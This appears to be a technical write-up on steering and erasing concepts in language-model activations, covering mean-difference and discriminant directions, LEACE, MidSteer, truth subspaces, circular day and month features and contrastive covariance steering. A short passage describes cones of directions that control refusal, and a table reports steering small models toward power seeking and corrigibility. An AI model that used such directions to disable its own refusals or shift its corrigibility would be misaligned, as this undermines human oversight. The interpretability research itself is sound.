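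For a convex, monotonic loss, every admissible predictor has β·Δμ > 0, where Δμ is the mean difference. To prove this, suppose β·Δμ is zero or negative, so the positives' average score is no higher than the negatives'. By Jensen's inequality, replacing each score with its class average can't increase the expected loss of a convex function. Now replace both class averages with the overall average. This doesn't lower the positives' score or raise the negatives', so the loss again can't increase. Every example now has the same score, so the loss is at least the trivially attainable one. The original predictor's loss was no lower, so the predictor wasn't admissible.

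Conversely, any β with β·Δμ > 0 becomes admissible if we multiply it by a small enough positive number and choose a suitable α. With the logistic loss, for example, adding a small multiple of β to the best constant predictor changes the expected loss at a rate of −π(1 − π)β·Δμ, where π is the share of positives. This rate is negative, so the loss falls.

Let u be a push of length 1. We want the u that makes the smallest value of u·β, over all admissible predictors β, as large as possible. If u points along Δμ, u·β is positive for every admissible β. If u points in any other direction, some admissible β has a positive inner product with Δμ but a negative one with u, so pushing along u would lower that predictor's score. The mean difference is therefore the only direction that never lowers an admissible predictor's score.

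The theorem guarantees the sign of the effect but not its size. If we mix 1% of an admissible predictor with 99% of the best constant predictor, the mixture is still admissible, because convexity keeps its loss below the trivially attainable loss. But its β is a hundred times shorter, so any push has a hundredth of the effect. Repeating this brings the guaranteed effect as close to zero as we like.

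The table shows how much a push of length 1 changes the score in the two-dimensional example, for three possible readouts of length 1. The second column gives the AUROC each readout would have as a probe.

| Direction of the readout | AUROC | Push along mean difference | Push along discriminant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept axis | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Discriminant, 33° below it | 0.88 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
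| 70° above it | 0.56 | 0.34 | −0.22 |

The discriminant steers backwards only in the last row, where the readout is barely better than chance. A capable model probably has a better readout. Suppose it detects the concept at least as well as the mean difference does, with an AUROC of 0.75 or more. The readout then lies between 0 and 52 degrees below the concept axis, and the push with the largest guaranteed effect is 26 degrees below the axis. That push changes the score by at least 0.90, while the discriminant changes it by at least 0.84 and the mean difference by at least 0.62. The mean difference does best under the theorem because the theorem allows for very poor readouts.

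Real models also violate the linearity assumption. With a linear readout, adding a vector changes every example's score by the same amount. But in Im and Li's tests, adding the mean difference made the matching answer more likely on some questions and less likely on others. In Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy test, the effect was negative at one class gap but recovered at two. No linear readout can produce either pattern. The theorem may still describe small pushes, because almost any smooth response is close to linear over a small range.

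### What erasure requires

*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves a second theorem, about removing a concept instead of adding it. No linear predictor can beat a constant predictor on any convex loss if and only if the two class means are equal.

Suppose we edit every activation h with an affine function, Ph + b. The new class means differ by PΔμ, so the edit removes all linearly available information about the concept exactly when it eliminates the mean difference (PΔμ = 0). Removing a probe's direction generally doesn't do this. In the two-dimensional example, projecting out the discriminant leaves the class means 1.08 apart, and a probe along the remaining direction has an AUROC of 0.60.

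Many edits satisfy PΔμ = 0, including setting every activation to zero. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the activations least, measured by the average squared distance. It whitens the activations, projects out the whitened mean difference and reverses the whitening. For a binary concept, this simplifies to

h − s(h)Δμ, with s(h) = ΔμᵀΣ_h⁻¹(h − m) / (ΔμᵀΣ_h⁻¹Δμ),

where m is the overall mean and Σ_h the total covariance. The score s(h) uses the discriminant direction, because Σ_h⁻¹Δμ points the same way as the discriminant. LEACE therefore uses the discriminant to decide how far to move each activation, and always moves it along the mean difference.

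In the example, LEACE replaces the horizontal coordinate with its best linear prediction from the vertical coordinate, which is 0.64 times the vertical coordinate. The average squared change is 2.5. Setting the horizontal coordinate to zero also makes the class means equal, but the average squared change is 5.2.

If we know each example's label, we don't need the discriminant to estimate it. A later EleutherAI post proves that when the labels are known, the smallest edit adds a multiple of the mean difference to each example. With balanced classes, it moves negative examples forwards and positive examples back, each by half the class gap. The post warns that this edit can leave non-linear traces of the label. In preliminary experiments, networks trained from scratch on the edited data often got better at recovering the concept.

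Equal class means can also leave information that a linear score could use. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that AUROC measures how well a score ranks pairs of examples, and this ranking can be better than chance even when no linear predictor has a lower expected convex loss than a constant. Suppose every negative scores 0, two thirds of the positives score 1, and the rest score −2. Both classes average 0, but the AUROC is 0.67.

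The erasure theorem doesn't fully explain why the mean difference steers well. It shows that removing a concept requires removing the mean difference, but not that adding the mean difference is the most effective way to induce the concept. Erasure has to prevent every possible linear readout from recovering the concept, whereas steering only has to change the readout the model uses.

### From erasure to switching

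In *MidSteer*, Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) extend LEACE to replacing one concept with another. A common way to remove a concept is to subtract an activation's component along the mean difference. They show that this is the same as LEACE if the activations have mean zero and identity covariance. Under the same conditions, subtracting twice the component, which reflects the activation, is the smallest edit that reverses the covariance between activation and label. For activations with other means and covariances, they derive a corrected reflection called LEACE-Switch.

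A reflection swaps two concepts, so when Gaintseva and colleagues used one to turn horses into motorcycles in an image model, it also turned motorcycles into horses. Their method, MidSteer, avoids this by requiring the edited activations to have the same covariance with the source concept as the original activations had with the target concept. When the two concepts are equally common, MidSteer moves activations along the target's mean minus the source's mean. A covariance-corrected score for the source concept determines how far they move, as in LEACE.

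They tested the three methods on Llama-2-7B-chat by switching toxicity to helpfulness. A classifier scored toxicity, a reward model scored helpfulness, and a language model rated from 0 to 10 how well the output preserved four unrelated concepts. These are the results at the highest strength in their main comparison:

| Method | Toxicity | Helpfulness | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.371 | 0.117 | 8.46 |
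| Plain reflection | 0.380 | 0.029 | 3.11 |
| LEACE-Switch | 0.346 | 0.116 | 8.47 |
| MidSteer | 0.281 | 0.117 | 8.48 |

The plain and corrected methods all move activations along differences of means, so the plain method's poor results aren't evidence against the mean difference as a steering direction. The methods differ in how they decide how far to move each activation. The plain method uses the mean difference itself as the probe that sets this distance. It also doesn't subtract the overall mean, so it shifts every activation by a constant amount that grows with the strength. Correcting for the covariance didn't always help. When switching violence to peace in the image model SDXL, the plain reflection reduced violence more than LEACE-Switch did at the same strength, though MidSteer reduced it most.

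### The displacement argument

Perhaps the most intuitive explanation is that adding the mean difference shifts an activation along the average difference between real examples, while a probe's weights also include corrections for nuisance features.

Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, give a formal version. They look for the affine function that gives the source class the same mean as the target class while changing the source activations as little as possible. This function adds the mean difference, Δμ, to every source activation. Any edit that matches the means must change the source activations by Δμ on average, and the mean squared size of a set of changes is never less than the squared size of their mean. The mean squared change is therefore at least ‖Δμ‖², and adding Δμ to every activation achieves this minimum. Singh and colleagues also derive an edit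 that matches the covariances, but it reduces to the same shift if the classes already have the same covariance, as in the example.

Probe weights often point in a very different direction from the mean difference. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares them for 150 probes, covering 25 tasks and three layers in each of two models. After conversion from filters to patterns, the probes had a median cosine of 0.99 with the mean difference. The raw weights had a median cosine with the pattern of 0.30 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.23 in Qwen-2.5-7B. The raw weights also varied more when the training questions changed. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) notes that the mean difference and the discriminant coincide when activations vary equally in every direction within each class, so this gap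 isn't inevitable.

But a push isn't necessarily effective just because it resembles a natural change. If later layers read the concept along the discriminant, a push in that direction changes their score more than any other push of the same length. In the example, a push along the discriminant changes the score by 1.00, while an equally long push along the mean difference changes it by 0.84. The EleutherAI post also acknowledges that the best push is along β if we know β. The displacement argument therefore needs a further premise, either about the model's readout or about side effects.

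### Which premise fits the data?

For small pushes δ, the side effect is approximately δᵀGδ for some matrix G. The push that changes the readout by a given amount with the smallest side effect points along G⁻¹β. The best push depends on both β and G:

| Model's readout β | Side effect depends on | Best push |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminant | length of the push (G = I) | discriminant |
| Discriminant | length relative to natural variation (G = Σ⁻¹) | mean difference |
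| Mean difference | length of the push (G = I) | mean difference |

In the second row, Σ is the within-class covariance, so the penalty on a push is large in directions where activations hardly vary. The best steering direction, G⁻¹β, is then ΣΣ⁻¹Δμ = Δμ, the mean difference, even though the model reads the concept along the discriminant.

Pushing along the wrong direction may add few side effects. *FishBack* (2026) gives a formula for the extra side effect of choosing a push with the wrong matrix. For the second row of the table in the two-dimensional example, the formula shows that pushing along the discriminant instead of the mean difference causes only about 5% more side effects for the same change in score. The increase is small because the discriminant lies almost entirely along one principal axis of the covariance. It could be much larger in a real model, where the variances differ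 more and a readout may combine many axes.

The experiments by Sadeghi and Becker test both premises. Their limit on side effects allowed pushes along a good detector 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong as those along the mean difference. If side effects depended on a push's length relative to natural variation, the limit would have required a shorter push along the detector, because detectors give more weight to low-variance directions. This version of the side-effect premise therefore looks wrong, at least on neutral text.

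The results also don't fit the hypothesis that later layers respond only along the detector. The detectors' cosines with the mean difference were at most 0.46, so pushing along the detector should then have had at least 2.8 times (1.3 divided by 0.46) the effect of pushing along the mean difference at the same side effect. The measured ratio at λ = τ was at most 1.00.

This leaves the possibility that later layers respond mostly to changes along the mean difference. That explanation fits the results for truthfulness in Llama and Qwen better than those for sentiment.

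Correcting for nuisance variation should also help the model read the concept, so it isn't obvious why a model would respond this way. One possible reason is that a discriminant corrects for the covariance of one small data set, while the model learned from a huge variety of texts in which the same features may be correlated differently. Sampling error in the estimated discriminant would also turn it away from the model's readout. A more direct test would be to average the gradient of the behaviour with respect to the activation over many prompts and compare it with the mean difference and the discriminant, because the gradient is the readout for small pushes.

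Later layers can also undo the effect of steering. *Stories in Space* (2026) reports that adding probe weights for happiness at one layer changed the probe scores there, but the change faded within a few layers and the model's behaviour stayed the same. The researchers attribute the fading to self-repair by the model. When they steered at a range of layers, the effect lasted to the output. Repeating the test with the mean difference would show whether models undo probe directions more readily than natural displacements.

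### Do probes use information the model ignores?

A probe only has to predict the label, so it may rely on features that don't influence the model's behaviour. Low-variance directions are one source of such features. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) checked a probe for them using a sparse autoencoder with a dictionary of 16,384 directions, called features. This network rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from the dictionary.

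One study examined a truth probe at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct that labeled statements true or false after the model was instructed to be deceptive. It ranked features in two ways: by how closely they aligned with the probe, and by how strongly the model's preference for "True" over "False" changed with each feature's activity. The top 100 features in each ranking had only 12 in common, though chance would give fewer than one.

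They then removed sets of 16 features, or the whole probe direction, and counted how often the model's answer flipped:

| What they removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| Whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| Features high in both rankings | 12.1% |
| Features most aligned with the probe | 6.8% |
| Random features | 0.7% |

The features most aligned with the probe changed the probe's score about three times as much as the features high in both rankings did, but flipped roughly half as many answers. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that alignment with a probe doesn't identify the features the model uses.

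The study gives limited support to the idea that this mismatch is why trained probes steer worse. Its probe, TTPD, comes from regressing the activations on two labels, one for truth and one for negation, and keeping the truth component. With balanced data, this is the mean difference between true and false statements, averaged over affirmative and negated statements. The mismatch therefore appeared in a direction much like the mean difference, which is supposed to steer well.

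The gradient ranking is also part of the problem, because it ignores how active each feature is. When Tiwari and colleagues selected 16 features by their actual contribution to the probe's score, removing them flipped 17.6% of answers, almost as many as removing the whole direction. Removing the top features in the gradient ranking flipped only 5.4%, so that ranking doesn't reliably show what the model uses either.

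The logistic probe that they left out is more relevant. Its training accuracy was at least 98% at every penalty they tried, but its weights changed drastically with the penalty. Of the 30 features with the largest weights in the unpenalised probe, about 23 remained at the weakest penalty and only about 4 at the strongest. Many different sets of weights fit the labels almost equally well, and the fitting procedure doesn't favour the ones the model uses. To test the explanation directly, one could split a logistic probe into its component along the mean difference and the remainder, then steer with each. If the remainder steers well, what the probe added does affect the model.

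### Cases where the mean difference loses

The clearest case is ReFT-r1, the trained direction in AxBench that steered more than twice as well as the mean difference. This result is consistent with the worst-case theorem, which applies when β is unknown, because training a direction on the text the model should write provides information about the model's readout that labelled activations don't contain.

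Sentiment is a harder test of the displacement argument, because intermediate directions beat the mean difference there. Full reviews may have given the wrong displacement for the shorter steering prompts. That would explain why the intermediate directions lost their advantage in Llama and Gemma once Sadeghi and Becker matched the texts. It doesn't explain why the advantage remained in Qwen, or why the advantage for truthfulness in Gemma grew.

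For sycophancy, the mean difference may have contained the difference between true and false claims by the user. None of the explanations rules out this kind of error. The worst-case theorem allows for uncertainty about the model's readout only if the readout still predicts the labels. A direction for agreeing with the user might not predict them when the claims differ between the classes. Singh and colleagues' result takes the class means as given, so the smallest shift between the two data sets includes any confound.

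The displacement argument is weakest when the pairs share no common displacement. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* finds that steering with the mean difference is less reliable when the paired differences point in different directions. If half the pairs differ by (2, 2) and half by (2, −2), the mean difference is (2, 0), which is 45 degrees away from every paired difference.

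## When one direction is not enough

When paired differences are split evenly between (2, 2) and (2, −2), the direction of their mean, (2, 0), accounts for only half of each difference's squared length. A concept subspace, a set of several directions that together represent a concept, could account for all of it. But noise and nuisance variation can also make paired differences disagree, so a researcher has to rule out both causes before adding directions.

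### Paired differences that disagree

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, computed a mean difference from 250 pairs for each of 36 behaviours in a Llama-2 chat model with 7 billion parameters, then steered the model on 500 new questions per behaviour. On about a third of the questions, steering made the answer that matched the behaviour less likely. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours, and was lower for behaviours whose paired differences had higher cosines with their mean.

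*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a longer version of the same study, also compares the average length of the paired differences with the length of their mean. This ratio would be 1 if all the differences pointed the same way, and it rises as they cancel. It was about 2 for the easiest behaviours to steer and above 4 for the hardest. If all the differences were equally long, their average cosine with the mean difference would be about 0.5 for the easiest behaviours and below 0.25 for the hardest. A second predictor of steerability was the distance between the two classes along the mean difference, relative to their spread. Both predictors had statistically significant rank correlations with the size of the steering effect and with the share of questions on which steering backfired.

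In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) report how strong such predictors are for six newer models and 38 data sets. Their signal-to-noise ratio is the squared length of the mean difference divided by the total variance of the two classes. Manifold capacity measures how few random dimensions are needed to separate the classes, and intrinsic dimension estimates how many dimensions the paired differences occupy.

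| Predictor | Correlation with steering effect, by model | Correlation controlling for data set |
|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69–0.82 | 0.74 |
| Average cosine with the mean difference | 0.63–0.82 | 0.65 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47–0.76 | 0.47 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16–0.39 | 0.33 |

The number of dimensions is the weakest predictor of the steering effect, and the correlation is positive, so a high number is not a good warning that steering will fail.

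Vector length may explain part of the stronger correlations. If the vectors keep their natural length, as in Contrastive Activation Addition, differences that point in similar directions have a longer mean, which steers the model more strongly at the same multiplier. The share of questions on which steering has the opposite of the intended effect is better evidence, because for small interventions vector length changes the size of the effect but not its sign.

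Low agreement between individual differences and their mean doesn't show that a concept has several dimensions. In the example with 4,096 coordinates and class means 4 apart, the concept has one direction by construction, but the difference between two unmatched texts has a typical length of 91, so its cosine with that direction is only about 0.04. To look for a real second direction, we can subtract the mean difference from the paired differences and compute the first principal component of the remainder in two separate halves of the data. Centring is useful here because we already have the mean. If the two components have a cosine near zero, the remainder is probably noise. If they agree, the pairs share a second source of variation, and reading the pairs that score highest and lowest on it can help show whether it belongs to the concept.

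### Clusters and leftover signal

Another sign is that different groups of examples have different local directions. In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) clustered a small Llama model's negative activations for corrigibility and computed a separate mean difference for each cluster. These local directions were far from the overall mean difference and formed clusters of their own.

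However, clustering only the negatives can create this pattern. Suppose we split unmatched pairs from the two-dimensional example by whether the negative text has a high or low nuisance value. The local mean differences are then about (0.6, −1.9) and (3.4, 1.9), which are 103 degrees apart, although the concept moves every activation by (2, 0). Clustering the midpoints of the pairs avoids this when the classes have the same covariance, because the midpoint is then uncorrelated with the difference. In multiple-choice data, answer letters may also cause the pattern.

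If a probe still detects the concept after we remove the estimated direction, we may also be missing a dimension, but this depends on which direction we removed. A linear probe for the same labels fails once we remove the mean difference, however many dimensions the concept has. If we instead remove a trained probe's direction, a second probe can succeed even when the concept has only one dimension. A more informative test is to remove the mean difference and then train probes within subgroups, such as affirmative and negated statements.

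### Extending the estimators

The difference of means extends to more than two classes. With K classes, we subtract the overall mean m from each class mean μ_c. These K vectors, weighted by class size, add up to zero, so they span at most K − 1 dimensions. Two classes therefore give only one direction, however complicated the concept is. We need finer labels, such as the kind of lie or the day of the week, to get more than one direction from the means.

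Multi-class discriminant analysis corrects these vectors for the within-class covariance Σ. It measures the spread between the classes by

B = Σ_c π_c(μ_c − m)(μ_c − m)ᵀ,

where Σ_c means a sum over classes and π_c is the share of examples in class c. The discriminant directions are the eigenvectors of Σ⁻¹B with non-zero eigenvalues. They span the same space as the vectors Σ⁻¹(μ_c − m), so there are again at most K − 1 of them. As with two classes, the corrected vectors are filters for reading the concept, while the uncorrected ones are displacements between classes.

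Keeping the top k principal components of the uncentred paired differences gives several directions without finer labels. For the pairs that differ by (2, 2) and (2, −2), the second moment is 4 along both axes, so the first component alone would be arbitrary, but the top two recover the whole plane. Any nuisance feature that varies strongly within pairs also gets a component, and principal component analysis (PCA) provides no way to distinguish it from part of the concept.

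Trained probes can supply several directions too. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection as a way to remove information such as gender from a model's representations:

1. Train a linear probe and scale its weights w to length 1.
2. Remove that direction from every activation by replacing h with h − (w·h)w.
3. Train a new probe on what remains.
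4. Repeat until a new probe does no better than chance.

The collected directions span a subspace that is useful for removing linearly readable information, but the later directions may have little to do with how activations change with the concept.

In the two-dimensional example, the first probe is the discriminant. After we remove it, the only direction left is (0.54, 0.84), which is 4 degrees from the nuisance direction. A second probe along this direction still has an AUROC of 0.60, but steering along it by one unit would move the nuisance feature forwards by 1.05 and the concept backwards by 0.09. The second probe would also detect the concept on new data, so good held-out accuracy doesn't show that a direction is part of the concept.

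### Choosing the number of dimensions

The dimension k should depend on how well the directions perform together. In the example above, a linear probe that uses both directions has an AUROC of 0.88, the same as the discriminant alone, so the second direction adds nothing. Any linear score computed from k coordinates is a projection onto one direction in the original space. More dimensions can therefore help a linear detector only if the best single direction is hard to estimate. Otherwise the benefit has to come from finer labels, a non-linear rule or a different intervention.

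A reasonable procedure is to fit subspaces with k = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on to the training data and compare them on a validation set. Related texts, such as both members of a pair, should stay in the same set. For detection, the comparison can use AUROC or accuracy across the finer classes. For steering, it should use the change in behaviour at an equal level of side effects. If several values of k perform about equally well, the smallest is preferable because extra directions can fit noise. The chosen subspace should then be evaluated on a third set of examples that was not used to choose k.

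### Truth in affirmative and negated statements

Labelling statements as affirmative or negated, as well as true or false, reveals a second truth direction. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found a two-dimensional truth subspace in several models, including LLaMA-3-8B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. One direction separates true from false statements whether or not they contain a negation. The other reverses for negated statements, so true affirmative statements lie on the same side as false negated ones.

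They describe the activation for a statement as

μ + τt_G + τp t_P,

where μ is the average activation for the statement's topic. τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction is t_G, and t_P is the one that depends on polarity, meaning whether the statement is affirmative or negated. The mean difference between true and false statements is therefore 2(t_G + t_P) for affirmative statements and 2(t_G − t_P) for negated ones. Adding these two mean differences gives the direction of t_G, and subtracting the second from the first gives the direction of t_P.

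If t_G is (1, 0) and t_P is (0, 1), these mean differences are (2, 2) and (2, −2), as in the pairs at the start of this section. With noise of variance 1 in every direction, the AUROCs are:

| Direction | Affirmative statements | Negated statements |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference from affirmative statements | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Mean difference from both kinds | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Separate mean difference for each kind | 0.98 | 0.98 |

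If t_P were 1.5 times as long as t_G, the direction estimated from affirmative statements would have an AUROC of 0.16 on negated ones, well below chance. This could explain why some truth probes give reversed results on negated statements.

The second dimension, t_P, improves detection only if we also know whether the statement is affirmative or negated. Otherwise, a high score along t_P could come from either a true affirmative statement or a false negated one. For steering, adding the difference of means computed from both kinds of statement moves every false statement towards truth along t_G but leaves its component along t_P unchanged. To correct that component, we have to push affirmative and negated statements in opposite directions along t_P.

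### Days and months on a circle

Language models can represent a concept as a circle, and adding one fixed vector cannot move an activation one step forward from every point on it. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) grouped related features from sparse autoencoders and found circular representations of the days of the week and the months of the year. They then changed the position on the circle in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B during questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, and found evidence that the models use the circles to compute their answers.

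Suppose the activations for the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. Moving one day forward is a rotation of 51 degrees, which displaces the activation by 0.87. The displacements from Monday to Tuesday and from Friday to Saturday have a cosine of −0.90, so they are almost opposite. The seven one-day displacements sum to zero, so their mean is zero. PCA of these displacements finds equal variance in every direction in the plane of the circle, so its top two components give the plane, but the choice of first component is arbitrary.

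Steering with a single displacement can move the day backwards. Adding the Monday-to-Tuesday displacement to Friday, for example, gives a point that is closest to Thursday and lies outside the circle, 1.32 from its centre. We can steer towards Tuesday from any day by replacing the activation's coordinates in the plane with Tuesday's and leaving the rest unchanged.

A plane in activation space may just contain two unrelated one-dimensional features, so Engels and colleagues define a feature as irreducible only if it doesn't split into independent parts or parts that never occur together. A circle meets this definition, because knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other. The truth subspace, by contrast, splits into two one-dimensional features if truth and polarity are independent in the data and affirmative and negated statements are equally common, because the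 signals along t_G and t_P are then independent too.

### Refusal as a cone

Refusal has another kind of geometry, in which many directions affect the same behaviour. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradients to search for directions that control whether a model refuses. They found several such directions and multi-dimensional cones of them. A cone contains every combination of its basis vectors with non-negative weights:

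a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a_k b_k, with every a at least 0.

Unlike a subspace, such a cone does not contain the negatives of its basis vectors, so it keeps the distinction between more and less refusal. If the k basis vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, two estimates can both lie in the cone and still be perpendicular to each other. The centre of the cone then has a cosine of 1/√k with each basis vector, which is 0.71 in two dimensions and 0.5 in four.

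This geometry may be one reason why quite different vectors can steer equally well. Braun and colleagues estimated vectors for each behaviour using seven kinds of prompt. The vectors for the same behaviour had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86, but their average effects were similar. This doesn't show that those behaviours have cones, since the vectors could instead share one useful component and differ in parts that have little effect.

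Wollschläger and colleagues also warn that perpendicular directions aren't necessarily independent. Later layers combine features non-linearly, so changing an activation along one direction can alter the effect of another.

### Using a subspace to filter one direction

A subspace can also help to estimate a single steering vector. Xenos and colleagues use one to remove confounds from a class mean, in a method they call contrastive covariance steering. It needs examples of several concepts, which serve as comparison classes for each other:

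1. Average the activations over the tokens of each text, then compute each concept's mean μ_c. The average of these means is μ_G.
2. Compute the target concept's displacement, δ_t = μ_t − μ_G.
3. For each class, compute the scatter S_c, the average outer product of h − μ_G with itself. This equals the within-class covariance plus δ_cδ_cᵀ, so it includes both the variation within a class and the distance of its mean from μ_G.
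4. Compute A_t = S_t − r × (average scatter of the other classes), where r sets how strongly to penalise variation in those classes.
5. Take the k eigenvectors of A_t with the largest eigenvalues. They span the directions in which the target's scatter most exceeds the penalised scatter of the other classes.
6. Project δ_t onto this subspace, scale the result to length 1, and add it to each token's activation in proportion to that activation's length.

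Suppose the concept is horizontal and the topic vertical, and that a skewed choice of topics gives a displacement of (2, 1), which is 27 degrees from the concept. Let the target's variance be 1 horizontally and 4 vertically, and the average scatter of the other classes 1 and 10. With r = 1,

A_t = [5 2; 2 5] − [1 0; 0 10] = [4 2; 2 −5],

with a semicolon between the rows of each matrix. Its top eigenvector is 12 degrees from the concept, so projecting onto it removes more than half of the error. With r = 10 the angle falls to 1 degree. The method would fail if the nuisance feature varied much more in the target class than in the others, because it would then reward that variation.

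Filtering worked in the test with the skewed topics. It lowered the direction's cosine with the topic from 0.849 to 0.071 and gave a steering score of 0.543, close to the 0.583 reached with topic labels.

They also compared methods on four benchmarks in three models. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B. AxBench scores run from 0 to 2, and the others from 0 to 100.

| Method | TruthfulQA | AxBench | Personality | Emotion |
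|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.5 | 0.17 | 60.7 | 23.2 |
| Written prompt | 71.9 | 1.03 | 70.4 | 76.7 |
| Mean difference | 84.8 | 0.48 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
| Filtered, k = 32 and r = 1 | 89.3 | 0.70 | 76.5 | 88.7 |
| Filtered, k and r tuned | 92.2 | 0.84 | 82.4 | 89.4 |

The method beat all six other activation-steering methods in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark when tuned, and in 10 with fixed settings. Projection also improved the ordinary mean difference by 0.28 to 0.36 points on AxBench, so the gain doesn't come only from measuring the displacement from μ_G. In 20-turn conversations with Qwen3-8B, the share of replies that were both fluent and on-concept fell from 93% to 80% with the filtered vector and from 36% to 10% with the mean difference.

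The advantage is less certain when text quality has to stay very high. The personality results include only settings that score above 85 out of 100 on both fluency and relevance. With a threshold of 90, the average improvement over no steering was 17% for the filtered vector, 18% for the mean difference and 25% for Linear-AcT, a method that rescales and shifts each coordinate. Xenos and colleagues also used the steering strength that scored best for each method, without checking it on separate test prompts, so all the steering scores are probably somewhat too high.

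The value of k, chosen by three-fold cross-validation, does not measure how many dimensions a concept has. For the concept of references to islands, it was 1 in Llama and Gemma and 32 in Qwen. In Llama, it was 1 for 17 of the 50 AxBench concepts. Whatever the value of k, the method adds one fixed direction to the model's activations, so its success is evidence that removing confounds helps, not that concepts are multi-dimensional.

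### Steering along a curve

Raval and colleagues let the steering direction depend on the activation. Their method, Curveball steering, uses kernel PCA, which performs PCA after implicitly adding products of coordinates as new features. They compute the class means in the resulting low-dimensional space and move each activation along the difference between them. They then use an approximate inverse to map the result back to the original activation space, where the straight step becomes a curved path. They also add back the part of the activation that the kernel representation leaves out.

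They tested two small models on multiple-choice behaviours and on the tone of free-form text. The first four rows show the increase in the probability of the matching answer, and the last four show the increase in a judge's score out of 100. Each cell lists the linear method first and Curveball second.

| Concept | Phi-3.5-mini | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 2.1% / 93.4% | 21% / 17% |
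| Self-awareness | 0.6% / 25.4% | 14% / 24% |
| Power seeking | 2.9% / 14.9% | 16% / 47% |
| Wealth seeking | 2.3% / 6.7% | 15% / 28% |
| Rudeness | 61 / 100 | 85.7 / 26.1 |
| Sadness | 85 / 100 | 15.4 / 19.5 |
| Excitement | 90 / 90 | 41.4 / 37.9 |
| Humour | 85 / 75 | 54.9 / 28.2 |

Curveball did better in seven of the eight multiple-choice comparisons, but in Llama it did much worse on humour and rudeness. The methods also weren't compared at equal side effects, so some of the larger gains could come from stronger steering.

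Raval and colleagues also try to measure curvature directly. They train autoencoders on the activations and divide the shortest distance between two points along the learned surface by the straight-line distance between their compressed representations. They interpret ratios away from 1 as evidence against linear geometry. But the two distances use different scales, so a perfectly flat autoencoder that multiplied its compressed coordinates by 10 would give a ratio of 10. The steering gains are therefore better evidence that some concepts follow curves, and the circles for days and months are better evidence still.

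### The price of extra dimensions

Each extra direction needs enough data to stand out from noise. In the 4,096-coordinate example, the first principal component needs more than 64 unmatched pairs to detect a displacement of length 4. If that displacement were spread evenly over k directions, each would add only 1/k as much to the second moment, and the threshold would rise to 64k² pairs, or 1,024 pairs for four directions. Finer labels also need more data, because they leave fewer examples for each class mean. Xenos and colleagues warn that their scatter estimates become unreliable with very little data, and Raval and colleagues generated 8,000 to 10,000 conversations per concept.

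More directions also give an intervention more ways to affect unrelated behaviour. If we add equal small pushes along k perpendicular directions, and the model is equally sensitive to each, the side effect is roughly k times that of one push. Replacing or removing an activation's coordinates in a subspace affects every other concept whose representation overlaps with it.

Finally, a position in a subspace has no single sign or strength. In the truth example, a true affirmative statement at (1, 1) and a false one at (−1, −1) are equally far from the origin, so the length of the projection can't distinguish them. To steer, we have to choose a target position and a rule for reaching it. For a false statement, we first have to detect whether it contains a negation, and a mistake would push the activation the wrong way along t_P.
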